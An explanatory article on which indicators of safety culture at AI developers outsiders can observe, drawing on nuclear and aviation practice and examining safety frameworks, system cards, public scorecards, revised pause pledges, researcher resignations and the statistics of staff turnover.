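# Which signs of safety culture at AI developers can outsiders observe?

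## What is safety culture, and what would count as a sign of it?

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety in everyday decisions. It shows most where the written rules give no answer, or where following them would mean missing a deadline. Nuclear operators and airlines have worked with the idea for decades. People now ask about it at AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these companies use their own judgement to decide many safety questions, including which tests to run on a new model, how long to run them, and whether a worrying result should delay a release.

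Nobody can observe a safety culture directly, so people have to infer it from indicators, which are observable things such as a published policy, a resignation or a meeting agenda. How reliable the inference is depends on the kind of indicator and on who is observing.

### Where the idea came from

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a group of nuclear safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, used it in their report on the Chernobyl accident. It spread quickly, but people used it loosely and had little guidance on how to assess it. The same group tried to fix both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted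 by their significance".

In 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. The statement defines safety culture as the values and behaviours that follow from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". This definition is easier to apply to an AI company than the earlier one because it focuses more on conflicts between safety and other goals. The statement has no legal force of its own. The NRC describes it as "not a regulation" and leaves plants to work out how to apply it.

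The 1991 advisers acknowledged that safety culture is hard to judge because qualities such as dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible. But they wrote that these qualities produce tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test for them. They also expected every organisation to say it already did everything they described, so they drew up more than a hundred questions that are hard to answer with a general assurance. For example, can anyone name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion? Does the corporate board have expertise in nuclear safety? What would an operator do on finding an apparent mistake in a written procedure? The advisers did not want people to use the list for yes-or-no scoring, because an organisation can carry out good practices mechanically and still lack the attitude that makes them work.

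### Artifacts, stated values and assumptions

Most assessors borrow their picture of culture from Edgar Schein, an organisational theorist at MIT. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), by a committee advising the US government on aviation safety, sets out the three levels in his theory, and each has a counterpart at an AI developer:

- Artifacts are the visible products and practices of an organisation, including how it rewards people and handles conflict. One example is a system card, the public document that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.
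- Espoused values are what the organisation declares about itself in mission statements, policies and speeches. A developer's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, belongs here when it promises to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards.
- Shared assumptions are the things that members take for granted and seldom put into words. When a safety test overruns, the engineers at a developer may all expect the launch date to move, or they may all expect someone to cut the test short.

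Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, argued that the only sensible way to describe a safety culture is in terms of its assumptions. To show how to uncover them, he described a colleague who asks groups of workers what the important rules of the job are, whether it is ever acceptable to break a given rule, and why. In one case in New York, workers down manholes took off their safety glasses on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see. An outsider could have learned from the rulebook that the company required glasses, and from a site visit that workers broke the rule, but the reason came out only when somebody the workers were willing to talk to asked them.

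Outsiders mostly stop at the first two levels because documents can be read outside the company, while assumptions come out in conversation, usually with a group, and an outsider needs permission to take part. Insiders also have trouble identifying these assumptions, since people rarely notice what they take for granted.

Some specialists put less weight on the hidden level. The psychologist James Reason, whose work shaped aviation's approach, looked mainly at what an organisation has and does, such as a reporting system that people use and that does not punish honest mistakes. According to the National Academies, regulators' lists of safety culture traits follow this approach. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), a guide for nuclear organisations, is closer to Schein. It compares culture to an iceberg and warns that managers rarely succeed by changing policies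 and procedures if the underlying values stay the same.

If Reason is right, an outsider who sees a working channel for safety concerns at an AI company has seen part of its safety culture, whereas on Schein's view they have seen a clue that still needs interpreting. The difference matters less in practice if "working" means that people use the channel and get answers, and establishing that takes far more than a policy document.

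### Leading and lagging, visible and verifiable

Lagging indicators record harm already done, while leading indicators change before harm occurs. The IAEA's advisers suggested tracking the number and severity of significant events at a nuclear plant, which is a lagging indicator, along with the backlog of work orders and the time safety systems spend out of service, which can give earlier warning. The National Academies' *Safety Culture and Its Assessment* (2022), an earlier report by the aviation committee, adds missed audits and rising staff turnover to the signs to watch. At an AI developer, a cyberattack carried out with the help of its model would be a lagging indicator, and the share of planned safety tests unfinished at launch would be a leading one.

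Leading indicators are the more useful kind where the worst accidents are rare, because a clean record may reflect luck. But they are harder to interpret, and there is little evidence that they predict major accidents, as opposed to workplace injuries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a confidential system for employees in its own safety office to report concerns. By January 2022, the system held roughly 400 reports, from a workforce of about 7,000. The count alone could mean that the office had many problems or that its staff trusted the system enough to use it.

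The second distinction, which depends on the observer, is between visible and verifiable indicators. An indicator is visible to a group that receives it, but verifiable by that group only if the group can check it without relying on the developer's word. Another episode at the FAA shows how an indicator can be visible without being verifiable. In late 2019, after two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the agency surveyed the same safety office, and about a quarter of the staff answered. The FAA kept the results private, but excerpts reached the press in 2020, including the finding that nearly half of respondents disagreed that the agency made data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure. The public could see that finding but could not examine the full results behind it. The National Academies committee tasked with drawing on the FAA's culture assessments had not seen the 2019 survey either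 and worked from newspaper accounts.

### One claim, five groups of observers

Suppose a developer says its staff can raise safety concerns freely. Five groups might want to know whether this is true, and each gets access in a different way.

| Group | Source of access | What it could see of the claim | What it could check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication | The written policy, if the developer publishes it; complaints that former staff make openly | What the policy covers and whom it leaves out |
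| Regulators | Legal duty | Reports that the law obliges the developer to file; complaints that staff send to the agency | The agency's own complaint files; company records and staff accounts where the law allows inspection |
| Auditors | Contract | The documents and people that the contract opens to them | What happened to a sample of past concerns, if the auditors choose the sample |
| Board members | Office | Management's summaries, such as how many concerns came in and how many remain open | The original files and the people involved, if directors ask for them |
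| Employees | Presence | How managers treated the last colleague who objected | Whether the claim holds in their own team |

The public is in the weakest position to judge. If no employee of a developer complains in public, the staff may have nothing to complain about, or they may be afraid to speak. Board members have much more authority, but they can easily end up depending on the executives whose claim they are supposed to test. A director who hears only from the chief executive gets a summary that someone else selected. This is probably why the IAEA's advisers asked whether operating staff attend board-level meetings to discuss the safety of their plants.

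Employees are best placed to see a company's assumptions about safety, but each sees only part of the company. Schein doubted that a whole organisation shares a single set of these assumptions. He distinguished executives, who think mostly about finances, from the engineers who design systems and the operators who cope with surprises. At an AI developer, a researcher on a safety team might raise objections every week without trouble, while someone on a product team has learned to keep quiet. An employee who has never raised a difficult concern hasn't tested how the company responds to one.

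In nuclear power, the regulator has the power to check this same claim inside the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats the "environment for raising concerns" as a separate trait of safety culture, and its guidance to inspectors, reissued in April 2025, includes sample checks for it. Inspectors read the plant's policies and training material, and they sit in on meetings to see whether people's behaviour encourages others to speak. They interview people involved in recent decisions to find out whether anyone dissented and whether the managers' response discouraged further dissent. They search the NRC's own files for allegations of retaliation. They also review records from the plant's alternative channel for concerns, which bypasses a worker's own managers, to see what happened to the safety issues staff raised there in the previous two years. A member of the public could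 attempt only the first of these checks, and only with the policies and training material the company had chosen to publish.

### What a full assessment looks like

Assessors in nuclear power combine five methods: document review, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and direct observation. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission* page, the outside teams it sends to study an organisation use all five to build an "image" of the culture, then compare that image with the agency's standards. The IAEA's guide for self-assessment also asks assessors to describe what the culture is before they consider what it should be, because an assessor who already has the ideal in mind tends to see it, or its absence, everywhere.

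The NRC's independent assessment is stricter about evidence. It is part of an inspection that follows serious performance problems at a plant, and the NRC wants every trait examined by at least two methods and by at least two people who collect their information separately. The NRC counts a finding as valid if different methods produce it, and as reliable if different assessors reach it. It also picks focus group participants at random, so that the plant's managers cannot select talkative and contented employees.

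The list of documents gives an idea of how deep the inspectors go. They ask for:

- root cause investigations of the failures that prompted the inspection, and any culture assessments from the past five years;
- a year of minutes from senior management meetings, including those on budgets;
- a sample of job performance reviews, with names removed, and papers on how the company decides managers' pay and incentives;
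- memos and e-mails between managers and staff about major reorganisations.

Researchers use minutes and reviews to try to tell whether an organization prioritized safety when it competed with cost or output. They also observe meetings and count, for instance, how often supervisors mention deadlines and how often they mention safety. An equivalent study of an AI developer would need the minutes of the meetings that approved a model's release and permission to observe the next one.

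Surveys are the cheapest method, but also the easiest to read too much into. The FAA's safety office ran one in 2023 with two questions on each of ten safety culture traits, which took the average employee less than eight minutes. Agency officials reported that staff felt free to speak up without retribution. But only 37% of the staff had answered, compared with the 70% or more that the NRC gets in its surveys, and people who distrust their managers may also distrust a questionnaire, even an anonymous one. The National Academies committee regards survey scores as a superficial snapshot, useful mainly for starting conversations about what lies behind them. In its 2022 report, the committee rated ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long period among the staff, as the best way to reach deep culture, but also as slow, expensive and hard to replicate.

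Specialists disagree about who should be in charge of assessing safety culture. The National Academies want the organisation itself to be responsible, since employees may read an outsourced assessment as a sign that management is not serious. The IAEA adds that looking for faults makes people defensive and reveals only the surface of the culture. Both points are reasonable if the aim is to improve the organisation. But an assessment that a company runs on itself, and that relies on privacy for candid answers, gives outsiders little they can verify.

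Even a regulator can also find a full assessment of safety culture too demanding. In 2020 the US transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for giving its inspectors no guidance on how to evaluate an airline's safety culture. An international group of aviation regulators had recommended the full mix of surveys, workshops and interviews. The FAA's safety office decided that this would take too many resources and too much specialist skill for routine oversight, so its researchers added prompts to the inspectors' existing data collection tools for recording behaviour that worried them. The National Academies committee judged that this may be enough to train inspectors to notice surface-level signs of a weak culture.

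## What can the public learn from safety frameworks, system cards and scorecards?

Developers publish safety frameworks and system cards, which bear directly on how they treat risk. Anyone can read these documents, and several research groups use them to grade developers, but checking their claims is much harder.

The simplest sign is whether a developer has published a safety framework, which outsiders can check without the company's cooperation. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of developers promised to publish one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not, including Mistral, Europe's leading developer, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. A missing framework may mean less in China, where regulation relies less on voluntary policies and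 public documents. The reviewers who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) received a briefing on this difference.

### Who decides, and who can say no

A safety framework matters most when a test result is bad and the launch date is close. Readers can check who decides whether to launch under the framework, and whether anyone can overrule a decision to go ahead.

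Most developers explain how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, and Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve at least half marks for these procedures. Fewer provide for a veto. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and can also decide without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the outcome. Under the framework Anthropic used until February 2026, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and its board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the reports behind it. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but in 2025 the company replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body at Google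 DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

An outsider can verify that a written policy includes a veto, but not whether anyone has used it or wanted to. A board that has never reversed a launch may have had no reason to, or it may have seen only what management chose to show it.

Vague thresholds weaken even a clear veto. Developers usually promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in OpenAI's 2023 framework was "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reviewed researchers' complaints about such wording, including that reasonable observers could disagree about what it covers. The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers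 with the same information would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Few developers come close. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve a score of 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. If a developer says its new model falls below a vague threshold, outsiders have no good way to disprove the claim.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, marked each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A mark of 0% means the company did not mention the matter, and 100% means its commitment was exemplary. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher initially marked most of the criteria and another marked those on governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The criteria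 fall into four groups, which count equally towards the overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
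| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of all twelve | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The overall scores run from 34% down to 8%, with a median of 18%. These scores are low, but they are measured against a deliberately high standard that older industries took decades to reach. The last row is a fairer comparison. It combines the best mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion, so a company that adopted the best existing practices among its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

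The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices combined score 75% and the median is 20%. Developers could borrow risk committees and internal audit from banking and aviation, which have long used them. In risk analysis, the best practices combined score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for measuring the risks of the most advanced models. If so, a low governance score is better evidence about a company's priorities than a low risk analysis score, because the company could have improved its governance with existing methods.

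Governance marks were especially low where someone independent might have challenged a decision:

- The median for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and it scored 75%.
- Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff independent of the people managing a risk check their work. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were among the seven, and the best mark was Microsoft's 50%.
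- Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had set up a formal management committee for AI risk.

Three of the criteria concern risk culture, which is what risk managers call much the same thing as safety culture. They cover what leaders say about risk, how the company builds awareness of risk into daily work, and whether staff can speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on building risk awareness into daily work. NVIDIA did best, with 75%, for promising to make risk awareness part of engineers' routines, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each got 50%, Anthropic for mandatory security training and xAI for saying it might survey its employees about important future developments in AI.

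These are weak grounds for judging a culture. xAI also scored 75% for speaking up, because it had committed to protecting whistleblowers, and 50% for its leaders' tone, partly because it had written that it "seriously considers safety and security". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence in 2026 and gave xAI an F for governance and accountability. The institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Outsiders can learn from a framework only that a company planned a regular safety drill. The drill would be a useful leading indicator if they could also confirm that it took place and what the company changed afterwards.

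Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice. Their method underrates companies with good practices but sparse documents, and overrates companies that write good documents but follow through badly. They add that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing. They also scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could earn points for thresholds set too high to catch anything. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's third place also warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as they disclose.

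### When a framework changes

Readers can often learn more by comparing a revised safety framework with the earlier version than by reading either alone, because they can see whether the developer weakened a promise and whether it explained why. California now requires large developers to justify material changes, but xAI and Google DeepMind both made instructive revisions before the requirement took effect.

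In February 2025, xAI promised in a draft framework that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the final version in August, it dropped this promise and changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it "may notify" them. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, a model xAI had released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests.

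Google DeepMind loosened its wording too. Version 2.0 of its framework set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 drops that figure and refers to "historical rates" instead. The company also allowed itself to justify a deployment by how little risk the model would add to what competitors had already released. Yet the Future of Life Institute counts the company's updates as progress, because they extended the framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company. The framework now covers more risks but commits the company to less on some of them.

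Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording in either case. Anyone with copies of the old and new versions can verify what changed and when, but not why. xAI may have decided that its draft thresholds were badly chosen, or it may have removed a threshold that its own model had already exceeded.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It specified the safeguards required at each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped this unilateral pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

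The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", Risk Reports and external review of those reports, as well as an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

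Competition is central to the case for the change, and Anthropic had already raised it in version 2.2. It wrote there that if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and that it might then lower its own requirements. On the day of the release, a member of Anthropic's staff wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to those commitments. In a later version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues note another argument for flexibility, which is that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. This is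 plausible, because the people who interpret a test have a reason not to find a result that would automatically stop the company's work.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the institute's findings suggest that voluntary safety commitments had begun to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

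The critics have the better argument about the pledge's purpose. A promise to pause is easy to keep when a developer is far ahead of its rivals. The promise matters when pausing would mean falling behind, and if it depends on what competitors do, it can lapse at that point. The NRC's definition of safety culture centers on this kind of conflict between safety and other goals. But Anthropic's defenders are right that the pledge was never as firm as it looked, because it had an escape clause. If the company would not have kept the pledge, the public is better off knowing.

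An outsider could fairly infer that Anthropic does not want to be bound to stop while other developers continue, and that it was willing to defend that position publicly. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive explanation with the revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic did well on one sign of safety culture, explaining the change, but badly on another, keeping the commitment.

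The documents do not show whether anything changed inside the company. Its leaders may have given up a belief, or they may have corrected a text that had never matched what they believed. Readers also cannot tell how many employees objected, or whether a model then in training made the old pledge inconvenient. In Schein's terms, an espoused value changed publicly, but the underlying shared assumptions may have changed years earlier or not at all. Minutes of the meetings where the revision was approved would help settle this, but Anthropic is under no pressure to publish them.

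Readers also have to keep track of revisions to the policy, which Anthropic changed four more times between April and July 2026. Anthropic's list of versions links a "redline", a copy with the changes marked, for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite from February. A redline of that rewrite might have been unreadable, but without one, readers had to compare the old and new versions themselves to find every commitment that had disappeared.

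### What a system card adds

Frameworks contain promises about future models, and a system card is a developer's account of what it actually did. Even the card's date is a useful sign, because anyone can compare it with the model's release date. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The public could see this broken promise without a leak or a whistleblower.

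The reason for a missing card is harder to establish. The tests may have been unfinished, the results may have been embarrassing, or nobody may have had time to write them up. In each case the developer launched the model without the card, which is evidence about its safety culture. A single late card could be an accident, but if a developer's cards are repeatedly late, its staff have probably learned that safety paperwork does not delay a release.

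A system card published on time can still contain little useful information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models. The companies reported many evaluations, but often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This overlap matters because a model may do well on questions it has already seen and badly on new ones. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, the co-chairs write that the leading developers are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm what they report.

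The section on outside testing is the part of a system card most worth reading. It should include who tested the model, what access they had and how long they had it. Testers who spend a month with the finished model, with its safeguards switched off, can find problems that others would miss in two days with an ordinary account. Readers can't judge how thorough the testing was from a list of names alone.

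Naming the testers gives journalists and researchers someone to ask. But the testers may not be free to answer, and the frameworks don't assure that they are. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies 0% on committing to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Testers may also depend on the developer through financial, governance or commercial ties. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to state any such ties to each outside evaluator, so that it could judge independence separately from the amount of testing.

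### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It publishes its index twice a year, and the July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

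The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies, and publish the answers. Seven outside experts, mostly machine learning professors and AI governance specialists, then give each company a letter grade in each domain they assess. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the domain grades to get an overall grade. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

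| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

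Four companies did not answer the survey. The institute still graded them on public evidence, but it counts taking part as one of the 37 indicators. A company that does not answer can therefore lose credit both on that indicator and on questions that only it could answer. The institute says it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. The reviewers also had substantive complaints about xAI, including large gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell how much the missing survey contributed to the lower grade, because the grading has no fixed weights and individual grades are confidential.

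Only two of the 37 indicators refer to culture or climate in their definitions. One is part of the review of safety frameworks. The other covers whether employees feel able to report AI safety concerns, and it draws on leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents, which lets reviewers look beyond written policy. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but the institute judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute warns that its focus on documents "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

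Averaging can also hide changes from readers who follow only the grades. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge between the two latest editions, and the reviewers criticised the change sharply. But the company's overall grade stayed at C+, and its safety framework still had the best grade of all nine companies.

### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower purpose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. Many indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the model after release. A company can earn these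 points by clearly describing a risky practice.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But the new indicators cannot fully explain the fall, because Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information that they had disclosed before. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

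The researchers ask companies to submit a report on their own practices. In 2025, 30% of the companies they contacted agreed, down from 74% the year before. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and used an AI agent to help find anything they had missed. A company that doesn't respond is therefore still scored on what it has made public, and participation is not itself a scored indicator. But companies that prepared their own reports and engaged with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into being scored.

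### Where the rankings agree and disagree

Five companies appear in all three assessments. The table ranks them against each other only, and leaves out everyone else.

| Company | Framework: Stelling and colleagues | Safety practices: Future of Life Institute | Disclosure: Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| Google DeepMind (Google for disclosure) | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
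| Meta | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

Google DeepMind's rank varies the most between scorecards. Stelling and colleagues placed it just behind Meta because they assessed only safety frameworks. Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on how it would model risks and monitor released models, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Broader scorecards also credit safety research and system cards, where Google DeepMind has more to show. The two frameworks' scores differed by only one percentage point, which is too small to mean much when the marks depend on judgement.

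DeepSeek is a starker case. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F and Meta a D+, yet DeepSeek scored 32 for transparency, one point more than Meta. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, which counts heavily in an assessment of safety. The transparency index covers disclosure about many other things, and Stanford CRFM found that companies that release their models' weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), as DeepSeek does, tend to score better on it. An outsider who used DeepSeek's transparency score as a proxy for safety culture would be relying on a measure designed for something else.

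The agreement about Anthropic and xAI is more reassuring, but the three verdicts are not fully independent. All three groups rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute also got its indicators for safety frameworks, and the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, though the institute's own panel did the grading. If Anthropic only writes better documents than its rivals, it would still do well in all three assessments.

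## What do departures, staff letters and incidents tell the public?

Besides safety frameworks and system cards, the public sees information that developers did not plan to publish, or that they published because someone else was about to. Employees resign and say why, staff sign open letters, and owners of computer systems discover that AI models have broken into them. A company has less control over these signs than over a policy document, but they appear irregularly, and outsiders usually cannot check the explanations that come with them.

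### Why people say they left

When a researcher resigns in public, outsiders can easily confirm the departure, but the reason is much harder to confirm. People often leave for several reasons at once, such as a better offer, exhaustion or a quarrel with a manager, and choose which ones to mention.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI within hours of each other. They had jointly led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote on social media that safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products", while Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. The public got nearly opposite impressions of the company from two people who had run the same team. Leike also complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. This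 claim was more useful because it could be checked against a promise OpenAI made in 2023 to give the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. But checking it required company records that the public could not see.

Two resignations in February 2026 also differed in how specific the stated reasons were. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several crises at once and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not name a decision he objected to. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Anyone could confirm that the advertisements existed, but they have little to do with how the company handles severe risks.

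Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. He had worked on pretraining, where a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

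Some coverage suggested that Coxon had seen more at Anthropic than he had. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) referred to what he saw in three years "at the lab", but the three years covered both companies, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he was worried about what would happen as the pressure to win increased. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of a problem with how Anthropic makes everyday decisions, and his interview is mildly reassuring about them.

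He said more about the assumptions that people within each company share. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced at length, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Outsiders rarely hear such a comparison from someone who has worked at both companies, but it is one person's impression, and he had little time to form his view of Anthropic.

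Coxon gave up money by leaving two months before his first shares would have vested. This makes it more likely that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the company.

The reply from inside Anthropic may be the better sign. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for keeping superhuman AI under control. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he also put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. At least one senior employee felt able to say something unflattering about his employer under his own name. But Anthropic's leaders also talk openly about catastrophic risk, so he was not contradicting them. A junior engineer who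 wants to delay a launch might get a different reception.

Many people leave without explanation, and some of them may have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

### How many departures are too many?

Reports that many people have left a safety team usually give the number who left, but not the number expected from ordinary turnover. Suppose a team has 30 members, and 15% of staff leave in an ordinary year. The expected number of departures is 30 × 0.15 = 4.5. If each person's decision is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* departures is C(30, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(30−*k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 30. Summing these chances from *k* = 8 to 30 gives about 7%, so a team with nothing wrong would lose eight or more people about one year in fourteen.

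Journalists notice whichever team is shrinking, rather than picking one team in advance and watching it. If the industry has ten such teams, each with a 0.93 chance of losing fewer than eight people in a year, the chance that none loses eight or more is 0.93^10, or about 0.48. At least one team would therefore lose eight or more people in about half of all years, even if no team had a problem.

The last column of the table assumes a troubled team, in which discontent has doubled turnover to 30%.

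| Departures in a year | One ordinary team | At least one of ten ordinary teams | One troubled team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 29% | 97% | 92% |
| 8 or more | 7% | 51% | 72% |
| 10 or more | 1% | 9% | 41% |

A troubled team is about ten times as likely as an ordinary one to lose eight or more people. If an outsider starts by assuming that one team in ten is troubled, learning that a particular team has lost at least eight people should raise the estimated chance that it is troubled from 10% to about 53%. Even then, the team is almost as likely to be ordinary as troubled.

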